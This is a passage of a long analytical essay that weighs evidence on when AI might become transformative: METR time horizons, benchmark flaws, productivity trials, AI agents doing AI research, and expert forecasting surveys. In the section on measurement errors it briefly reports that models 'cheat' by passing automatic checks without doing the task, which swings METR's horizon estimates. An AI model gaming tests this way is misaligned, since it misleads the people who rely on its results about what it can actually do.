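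Anthropic's models look like an exception. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the test results behind METR's estimate that the pace has doubled. The models' scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Naam points out that Anthropic had been behind and was partly catching up. A company that is catching up improves faster than the best score in the field, so Anthropic's models could have sped up even if the best score kept rising at a steady rate.

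Whether the acceleration is visible also depends on which models are included. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have seen an unchanged rate with a single jump at Mythos. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reasons for caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. Outsiders can't settle the matter themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

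### Errors in the measurements

METR's collection has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the other 26. Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving METR with few failures to set an upper limit. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that these gaps make it hard to tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical accident.

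Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to its better testers. It would then have underestimated how long those tasks take, which could change the doubling time too.

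Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that they hardly get harder for AI as the time people need for them rises from about 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was near the low end of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the growth in time horizons after 2023 overstates the improvement in ability.

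This doesn't explain the most recent growth, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch, with a horizon of one hour, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about a year later. That is 3.6 doublings, or one about every three months. Even at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, the horizon would have doubled every five months, still faster than the long-run trend.

How METR scores cheating can matter more than all of this. A model cheats when it passes the automatic check without doing the task. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs with cheating. The highest figure is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, a bigger gap than between 12 hours and a month of work. METR didn't consider these figures robust.

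Other tests have similar problems. ARC-AGI-3 puts AI into unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software through which it receives a problem and acts on it. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features designed by OpenAI. The standard harness is better for comparing models, while the other may be closer to what a customer can get out of Astra. Both scores are far above the best model's score in March, which was about 0.5%.

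A test can also contain faulty questions. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test on which *AI 2027* had been too optimistic. It found that at least 59.4% of those problems, about 82 or a sixth of the whole test, could reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise scores rather than lower them. A forecaster who expected 85% and saw 74.5% may have been wrong about AI, the test, or both.

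### Marcus's objection

When METR published its result for Mythos, many people on Twitter panicked, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph and that nobody could still measure the limits of AI's abilities. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that success half the time is a low standard, that the tasks all concern software, and that a real software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years. He also thought that much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters, which run the programs a model writes. In his view, that progress therefore didn't show that making models larger would keep improving them.

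Naam is right that reliability makes a big difference. He gives Mythos an 80% horizon of about four hours. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, the slope b of METR's curve is 1, and the curve would put the 95% horizon at about 50 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 10 minutes. These are only rough extrapolations, because METR hasn't measured reliability that high, which would take many more short tasks.

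How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A mathematician with software that checks proofs can throw away the bad ones and ask again, but a hospital can't do that with drug doses. Asking again also helps only on some tasks. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with many reruns, it would solve only about two thirds of the tasks.

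A stricter standard gives shorter time horizons, but METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability. Mythos's time horizon is four times as long at 50% as at 80%, a gap of two doublings. If horizons double every four months, then in about eight months AI would be able to do at 80% reliability what it now does at 50%. Marcus's point about tools matters mainly to people who want to know what causes progress. A company whose software gets fixed has little reason to care whether the model or the code interpreter made the fix possible.

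The usual reply to his complaint about software is that many separate measures rise together. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's method to a different set of machine-learning problems and found that a single curve fitted the results well from June 2023 to February 2026, although language models had to estimate how long the problems would take humans. Scores on the Epoch index and ARC-AGI-3 have also risen quickly. It is unlikely that a separate flaw in each test produced all these gains.

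These measures could still share a flaw. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too contrived for us to learn much about real work from them. A computer scores every task, no other people or AI systems are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Most AI tests share at least the first feature, because automatic scoring is cheap and objective. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, so AI companies have been training their models on the kind of problem that tests contain. Agreement among the tests is therefore good evidence of rapid progress on tasks a computer can check, but much weaker evidence about other tasks.

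### Judgment and real work

METR has begun to test some of what its original tasks left out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. In one new task, models designed tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

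Models are improving at these tasks as well. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is fairly low. Two verbal ratings are also not enough to calculate a growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like this to remain hard to establish.

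Naam compares the charts with figures on how AI performs inside the companies that make it. He estimates that, at 80% reliability, AI can do real research tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. When he extends METR's trend with the Epoch index, he gets a task length 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. If that ratio stayed fixed, performance on real work would lag the chart by five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make the lag grow.

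The company figures may understate progress. According to iXBT, OpenAI warned that its staff may have given AI different tasks as the models improved. If they gave it harder work each month, the success rate would rise more slowly than the AI's ability. Even so, the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% by the autumn.

Karnofsky compared forecasting transformative AI to watching a pan of water heat from 70°F to 150°F. There are no bubbles yet, but anyone who knows that water boils at 212°F can predict them. Nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI. AI might be able to automate research once it reaches a month on METR's scale, or not until it reaches ten years. At four months a doubling, those thresholds are only about 28 months apart, so a forecaster can be wrong about the threshold by a factor of 120 and still get the date roughly right.

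Forecasting transformative AI from METR's time horizons only works if there is a horizon at which AI becomes transformative. If AI could do any checkable programming task, however long, but couldn't tell which research questions were worth asking, people would still have to choose the questions. A forecaster therefore has to argue that judgment improves along with the horizon, or that researchers can do without much of it. The forecaster also has to explain how AI would get past slow physical experiments, such as those that require samples to age.

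How far the trends should move someone depends mostly on whether they think AI's judgment will improve along with its performance on checkable tasks. Someone who thinks judgment might lag could put the chance of seeing gains this fast by now at 90% if AGI is coming by 2036 and 30% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises Davidson's 8% probability of AGI by 2036 to about 21%. Someone who thinks judgment nearly always comes with such gains might lower the 30% to 9%, for a ratio of 10 and a probability of about 47%. Since Davidson's 8% already assumes rapid growth in computing, both should count only the gains beyond what they would have expected from that growth.

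## Experiments and data from AI in use

Higher test scores don't guarantee that anything has changed outside the tests, so some skeptics would instead judge AI by its effects on the world so far. This avoids guessing how scores relate to real work, but it raises the question of how soon the effects of a transformative technology should be visible and where they should appear first.

### "Show me"

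DeBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, asks people who predict a revolution to look around and report whether one has happened. He writes that cars remade the American landscape within 25 years of becoming a mass consumer product, and that electrification visibly changed how towns looked from above at night. But a film shot in 2015, he says, looks much like one shot in 2025. He will be impressed by AI's changes when somebody can show them to him rather than predict them.

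It is fair to demand this of anyone who says that AI has already changed everything. It is a much weaker test of a forecast, because deBoer's own examples took a long time. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so allowing it the same 25 years as the car would mean applying his test in 2047.

DeBoer replies that people who appeal to a lag start from technologies that succeeded, such as the internet, and treat every setback as a temporary delay before a certain success. He thinks they forget cases like the Human Genome Project, which very clever people expected to transform medicine quickly but which led to much less. He is right that a slow start is common among failures too. Anyone who uses the lag as a defence has to explain what causes it and how we could tell a slow success from a failure.

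### Why the effects could take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton, try to explain the lag in their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology and a later guide to it. Unlike deBoer, they expect AI to have profound effects, and they compare it to electricity. Their argument for slow change goes roughly like this:

1. A technology passes through four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them.
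2. AI helps or harms people when they use it, so progress at the first stage has little effect by itself.
3. Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but people change their habits slowly and institutions change even more slowly. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the costs of this are obvious.
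4. Many of the limits lie outside AI, in things like regulation and competition, so making AI more capable doesn't remove them.
5. AI will therefore transform the economy gradually, even if its abilities keep improving fast.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the essay, gives the timescale as decades.

Most of the disagreement is about step 4. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in fields like law, productivity gains can lead to an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents ten times faster, they may file more of them. Better AI wouldn't help with that, but it might well remove some other limits. People need time to learn a tool with odd strengths and weaknesses, whereas a company can put a capable new employee to work within weeks. AI that behaved like a good remote colleague would require much less adjustment, though it still couldn't sign prescriptions until the law allowed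 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, from access to it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. In a 2024 survey, about 12% of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan reports that 40% of American adults used AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if AI doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would rise by at most 3.5%. These figures are useful for their period, but they describe people using chatbots before AI agents that work alone for hours became common.

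New models can't do much to test this view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow whatever the latest model can do, so they say people shouldn't have moved towards the view when GPT-5 disappointed them, and shouldn't move away from it if somebody announces a breakthrough tomorrow. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

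### What would count against a late, sudden change

People who expect faster change can accept most of this and still think the present is a poor guide to the future. CFG argues that some routes to transformation, such as speeding up science, don't require many people to adopt AI. It also points to the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past inventions. If these arguments are right, the economy could look ordinary until shortly before it changed.

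Under this theory, an ordinary economy is weak evidence against forecasts of transformative AI. Suppose there is an 85% chance of seeing no dramatic economic effects by the end of 2026 if transformative AI will arrive by 2036, and a 97% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is about 0.88, which lowers a 20% probability to 18%. DeBoer's observation should therefore move people only slightly toward his view.

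The theory becomes testable once its supporters say what should change first. If organisations just need time to learn, companies that adopted AI early and used it heavily should pull ahead of the rest. If AI will speed up research before anything else, the change should appear first in AI laboratories. If AI did most of the work there for several years and progress got no faster, that would be strong evidence against a sudden transformation. There is already some evidence on both points, most of it about programming.

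### Two trials with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, METR, 2025) reports the best-known controlled trial of AI at work. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had to define each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't appear more productive by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

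| Forecast or result | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before each task | 24% less |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers thought afterwards that it had taken 80. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been very small, but the interval excludes the speed-up that everyone expected.

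Screen recordings and interviews suggest why AI slowed the programmers down. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects extremely well, while the AI lacked much of the unwritten background. Becker and colleagues thought that AI might give a substantial speed-up on new projects or unfamiliar code, and warned readers against generalising. METR (2025) was particularly worried about such generalising because its research on time horizons, published shortly before, had suggested that AI was more capable. The two results are compatible, since time horizons compare AI with people who are new to a task.

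The programmers' estimates of AI's effect on their work differed from METR's measurements by 39 percentage points. If people can be that wrong about their own work, surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them are weak evidence, including the report from Anthropic's engineers that AI had made them about four times as productive.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained about posts that presented the 18% figure as a proven productivity boost.

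METR itself considers the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made programmers less willing to take part. Some also found it hard to report their hours because they did other work while an AI agent was running.

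METR seems right that AI was likely speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, and that its data are very weak evidence of how much. The change among the returning programmers, from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up, is a good reason to stop citing the 2025 result as though it described current AI. Their reluctance to give AI up shows that they value it, but not necessarily that it makes them faster. The programmers in the first trial also valued a tool that was slowing them down, perhaps because it made the work less tiring.

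Randomised trials are the best way to measure how AI affects the speed of a given task. They don't measure what happens when a company reorganises its work around AI, and they get harder to run as AI gets more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it in the control group.

### Why faster coding leads to a smaller gain in software

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that did reorganise. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. At the end of that period the average active developer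 was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

Some of this increase would have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes that affected the whole company in the same month, their main estimate fell to 1.46 times. Using two stricter methods, they estimated the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant at the 5% level. They think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but say they can't determine its exact size because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

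The extra work seems to have been real. The typical pull request got longer, and the share of changes that developers later had to reverse didn't rise. The gain also grew over time, from about 1.5 times after three months of using AI to 2 times after nine. Learning could explain this growth, but AI models were also improving during those months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two causes. Adoption raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022. In older ones the estimated increase was only 12%, which may be no effect at all. The smaller increase in older collections fits METR's first trial, in which the programmers were working on projects about ten years old.

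The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each had twice as many to review. The share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. If the AI reviewers are good, the company has removed a bottleneck, but if they miss faults that will surface in a year or two, it has partly just postponed the work. The data on reversed changes are too coarse to show which of these has happened.

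More pull requests also don't necessarily lead to more software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare those who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with a programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the paper found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

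They attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra AI is useless without extra human effort, as extra left shoes are useless without right ones. To see what 0.25 implies, suppose that coding and the remaining human work, such as deciding what to build and testing it, are equally important:

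output = (½ × c⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here c is the amount of coding and h is the amount of other work, and both equal 1 before AI. The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If coding rises by 180% (c = 2.8) and h stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the result is close to the 30% increase in releases. Other work limits output here, as waiting for samples to age did in the laboratory, but less severely.

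The same formula is also the best argument for a late, sudden change. If AI multiplied the other work by 2.8 as well, output would rise by the full 180%. Where bottlenecks are strong, AI could bring small gains for years and then large ones soon after it takes over the last human steps. If this is right, releases should start catching up with commits as AI does more of the testing and planning. If each new generation of tools raises commits but not releases, the human steps are proving hard to replace.

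Total app use didn't increase because of a different kind of limit. People have only so many hours to spend on apps, even if programmers work ten times faster.

### Companies, profits and young workers

If AI were already transforming the economy, company surveys should show it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years for half of firms to use it. Adoption could speed up, since many technologies spread slowly at first. But the figure overstates how much firms rely on AI, because a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts as a user.

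*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is disappointing for anyone who expected quick returns, but profit is a poor measure of how useful a technology is. If every accountancy firm halves its costs and competition forces them all to cut their fees, clients gain and profits barely change.

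Employment data might show effects that don't show up in profits. In a 2026 update to Stanford's "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI could well be the reason, since it is often good at the routine tasks that companies give to beginners. But occupations weren't exposed to AI at random, and many of the exposed jobs are in industries, such as software, that may have cut entry-level hiring for other reasons.

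Even if AI caused the entire gap, this would be a serious problem for one group of workers but far from a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Economic data are good evidence that no such change has happened yet. They are little help in predicting whether one will, because an economy on Acemoglu's path, where yearly gains are too small to notice, would look much the same in 2026 as one ten years from explosive growth.

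### AI doing AI research

The laboratories are a better place to look for early signs. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could handle a whole research project. The test used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published, so the AI couldn't find the answers online. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for running experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its work as if reviewing it for the conference.

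The human experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments, but they lacked judgment. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. An AI reviewer available to the agents repeatedly rejected their drafts, often for the same faults that the experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways.

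Twelve of the study's authors made predictions before the results were in. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. That didn't happen, so these experts on AI agents had underestimated how well the agents could do the practical work.

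With only two projects, an agent that succeeded at 30% of such questions would still fail both about half the time. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect slow change, co-wrote the study. But scores of 1 and 2 aren't borderline, and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others could check them. A bigger uncertainty, which they acknowledge, is how much progress at the leading laboratories depends on open-ended questions. If most of that progress comes from improving a clear measure step by step, AI could speed it up a great deal without the judgment these agents lacked.

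Only the laboratories have direct data on how much AI contributes to their own research, and outsiders mostly have to rely on what they report. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. The company also said it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

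These two findings are consistent, because the share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI. If those had taken no human time, developers could have produced ten times as many pull requests, but they produced about twice as many. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and has raised the output of code by 3.6%. If Claude did 26% of the work without using any of researchers' time, and they spent the time saved on the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so the true figure could be higher. METR's later estimate of about twice the historical rate is uncertain, and too recent to show that the faster pace will last.

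Naam, whose September 2026 article is titled *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, considers OpenAI's results on real research tasks flat. But OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled. Help Net Security (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

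The number of interventions may be the most useful figure the laboratories could publish regularly, because it tracks the human effort that limits the gains everywhere else. If it fell close to zero and the pace of progress stayed the same, people who expect AI research to take off would have to explain what else was holding progress back.

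## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and interested parties

Few readers can judge for themselves whether AI research is about to speed up sharply, and the laboratories haven't published the figures that would help most, so many people ask what the experts think. Asking experts works well on most subjects. A patient can trust a cardiologist without reading any trials, because cardiologists treat thousands of similar cases and find out which of their predictions came true. AI experts have had no such practice in forecasting transformative AI, because nobody has seen it arrive.

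### What AI researchers expect

The best-known evidence about expert opinion comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI research venues in 2022, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

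They asked some of these researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others, chosen at random, the same about every *occupation*. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The task question produced a date of 2047 and the occupation question 2116, the dates that Sarma and colleagues cite. These dates should be close together, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

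Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. The people who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Also, only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

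An even smaller change in the question also had a large effect. Half the researchers gave the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%, and the other half estimated the chance for particular years. On the question about tasks, the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away. The published dates weight both formats equally.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a re-analysis of the survey, found that people have reported the date for tasks (2047) far more widely than the date for occupations (2116). Anyone who says that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" is quoting a real result, but a skeptic could quote 2116 just as accurately.

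AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the date at which respondents put the odds at even had moved to 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The gap between the two dates had narrowed only from 69 years to 56. The response rate was 10%, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies.

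In 2016 the researchers had put the date for tasks at 2061, so over eight years the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the forecast, though the evidence comes from a small dataset. The latest wait of 18 years fits that pattern, but the 2016 wait of 45 years did not. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which suggests that the researchers were responding to what AI could do.

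If so, they may have more changes to make. They answered before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every later model on METR's chart came out. In 2023 they also thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of manuscripts written by one of its models, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If such journals accept even a few of them, that forecast was almost two decades too late.

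### Who enters the field and who replies

When only 10% or 15% of people respond to a survey, those who reply might differ from those who don't. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI had less reason to open the survey and would have answered it differently.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because questions about extinction annoyed them. The survey also asked how much people had thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about this little or very little gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as everyone else.

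This is a good answer on extinction but a less complete one on dates, because someone could ignore AI's social effects and still be unusually optimistic about the technology. The one relevant comparison suggests the published dates are slightly too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than the others did.

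A harder problem is that everyone invited had chosen to work on AI. Someone who thought in 2015 that neural networks were a dead end would probably have gone into another field. The 2024 survey may also have the opposite bias. AI Impacts thinks it underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on.

Researchers at AI companies seem to expect faster change than academics do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers may know about results that outsiders haven't seen. They may also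 have joined because they already expected AI to be transformative, and they work among colleagues who agree. Interviews can't establish how much each of these factors contributes to the difference.

### Why the published dates differ by decades

Other groups get very different dates by asking different people about different events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 round. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews.

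| Forecast | Event | Condition | Result | When people answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | Even odds by 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | None stated | Even odds by 2098 | December 2024 |
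| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100, which experts consider 80% likely | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | April and May 2026 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of tests, including exam questions and an old video game | None | August 2028 | July 2026 |
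| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including the assembly of a model car | None | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Cybernews poll | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | None | 22% say it exists, and another 44% expect it within five years | October 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI research speeds itself up in an "intelligence explosion" | None in the title of its update | 2027 | November 2026 |

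The conditions are easy to overlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is the median only if AGI arrives before 2100. Experts give that an 80% chance, so their chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%. Their unconditional date for even odds must therefore be later than 2050. (This is approximate, because it combines the median answers to two questions.)

In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. Expecting a 23% share amounts to giving rapid progress a 23% chance if the panelists are bound to be unanimous, but if they are bound to disagree, an expert could expect that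 share and still be certain that most of the panel won't call progress rapid.

Definitions account for much of the spread. The dates in the table range over 71 years, from 2027 to 2098, and a change of wording within a single survey accounts for 56 of those years. But AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people would easily meet the institute's definition, which leaves out physical work, so the institute's date should be earlier than 2042 unless panelists would take years to agree that AGI had arrived. It is at least eight years later, even though the institute's panelists had seen more than a year of further progress. The two groups therefore evidently disagree about AI itself as well as how to define it.

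The Cybernews poll gives another reason to be careful with single figures. About 66% of the researchers polled thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both views. They may expect the breakthrough soon, but predicting a breakthrough is much riskier than extending a trend.

The AI Futures Project titled its November 2026 update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The group uses detailed models, but it acknowledges that its *AI 2027* scenario also relies on intuitive judgment. All the other forecasts in the table rely on intuitive judgment too, but the group's models at least let critics see where it enters, for example in the assumed effect of AI on research speed.

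### Whether anyone is an expert on this

In his 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky argues that no field of experts studies when transformative AI will arrive. Forecasting it draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics, history and probability, and no job or qualification covers them all. He thinks relying only on AI researchers would be like relying on solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. Both groups know part of the subject, but building a technology is different from forecasting its effects.

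The survey results support him. Experts' answers changed by decades when the question was about occupations instead of tasks, which shouldn't happen if they had well-worked-out views on a date. Karnofsky himself saw signs that AI researchers weren't thinking very hard about the question.

Karnofsky then considers a skeptic who finds the discussion too small and insular, and who wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised each other's work and reached a consensus, as climate scientists have. He sympathises with the worry but objects in general to rules that would make people overlook the most important century. He also argues that transformative AI might arrive before the consensus does, and that critics are more likely to look for mistakes in an idea once people take it seriously.

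The argument about time is the strongest, but it is a better reason to prepare for transformative AI than to believe the forecasts. Karnofsky's point about criticism is partly right. Open Philanthropy wrote detailed reports to give outsiders something definite to criticize, and it paid experts to review several of them. The reviewers found significant faults, but none that Karnofsky considered fatal. This is moderately reassuring, though Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and reviewers can miss a flaw that lies between their specialities.

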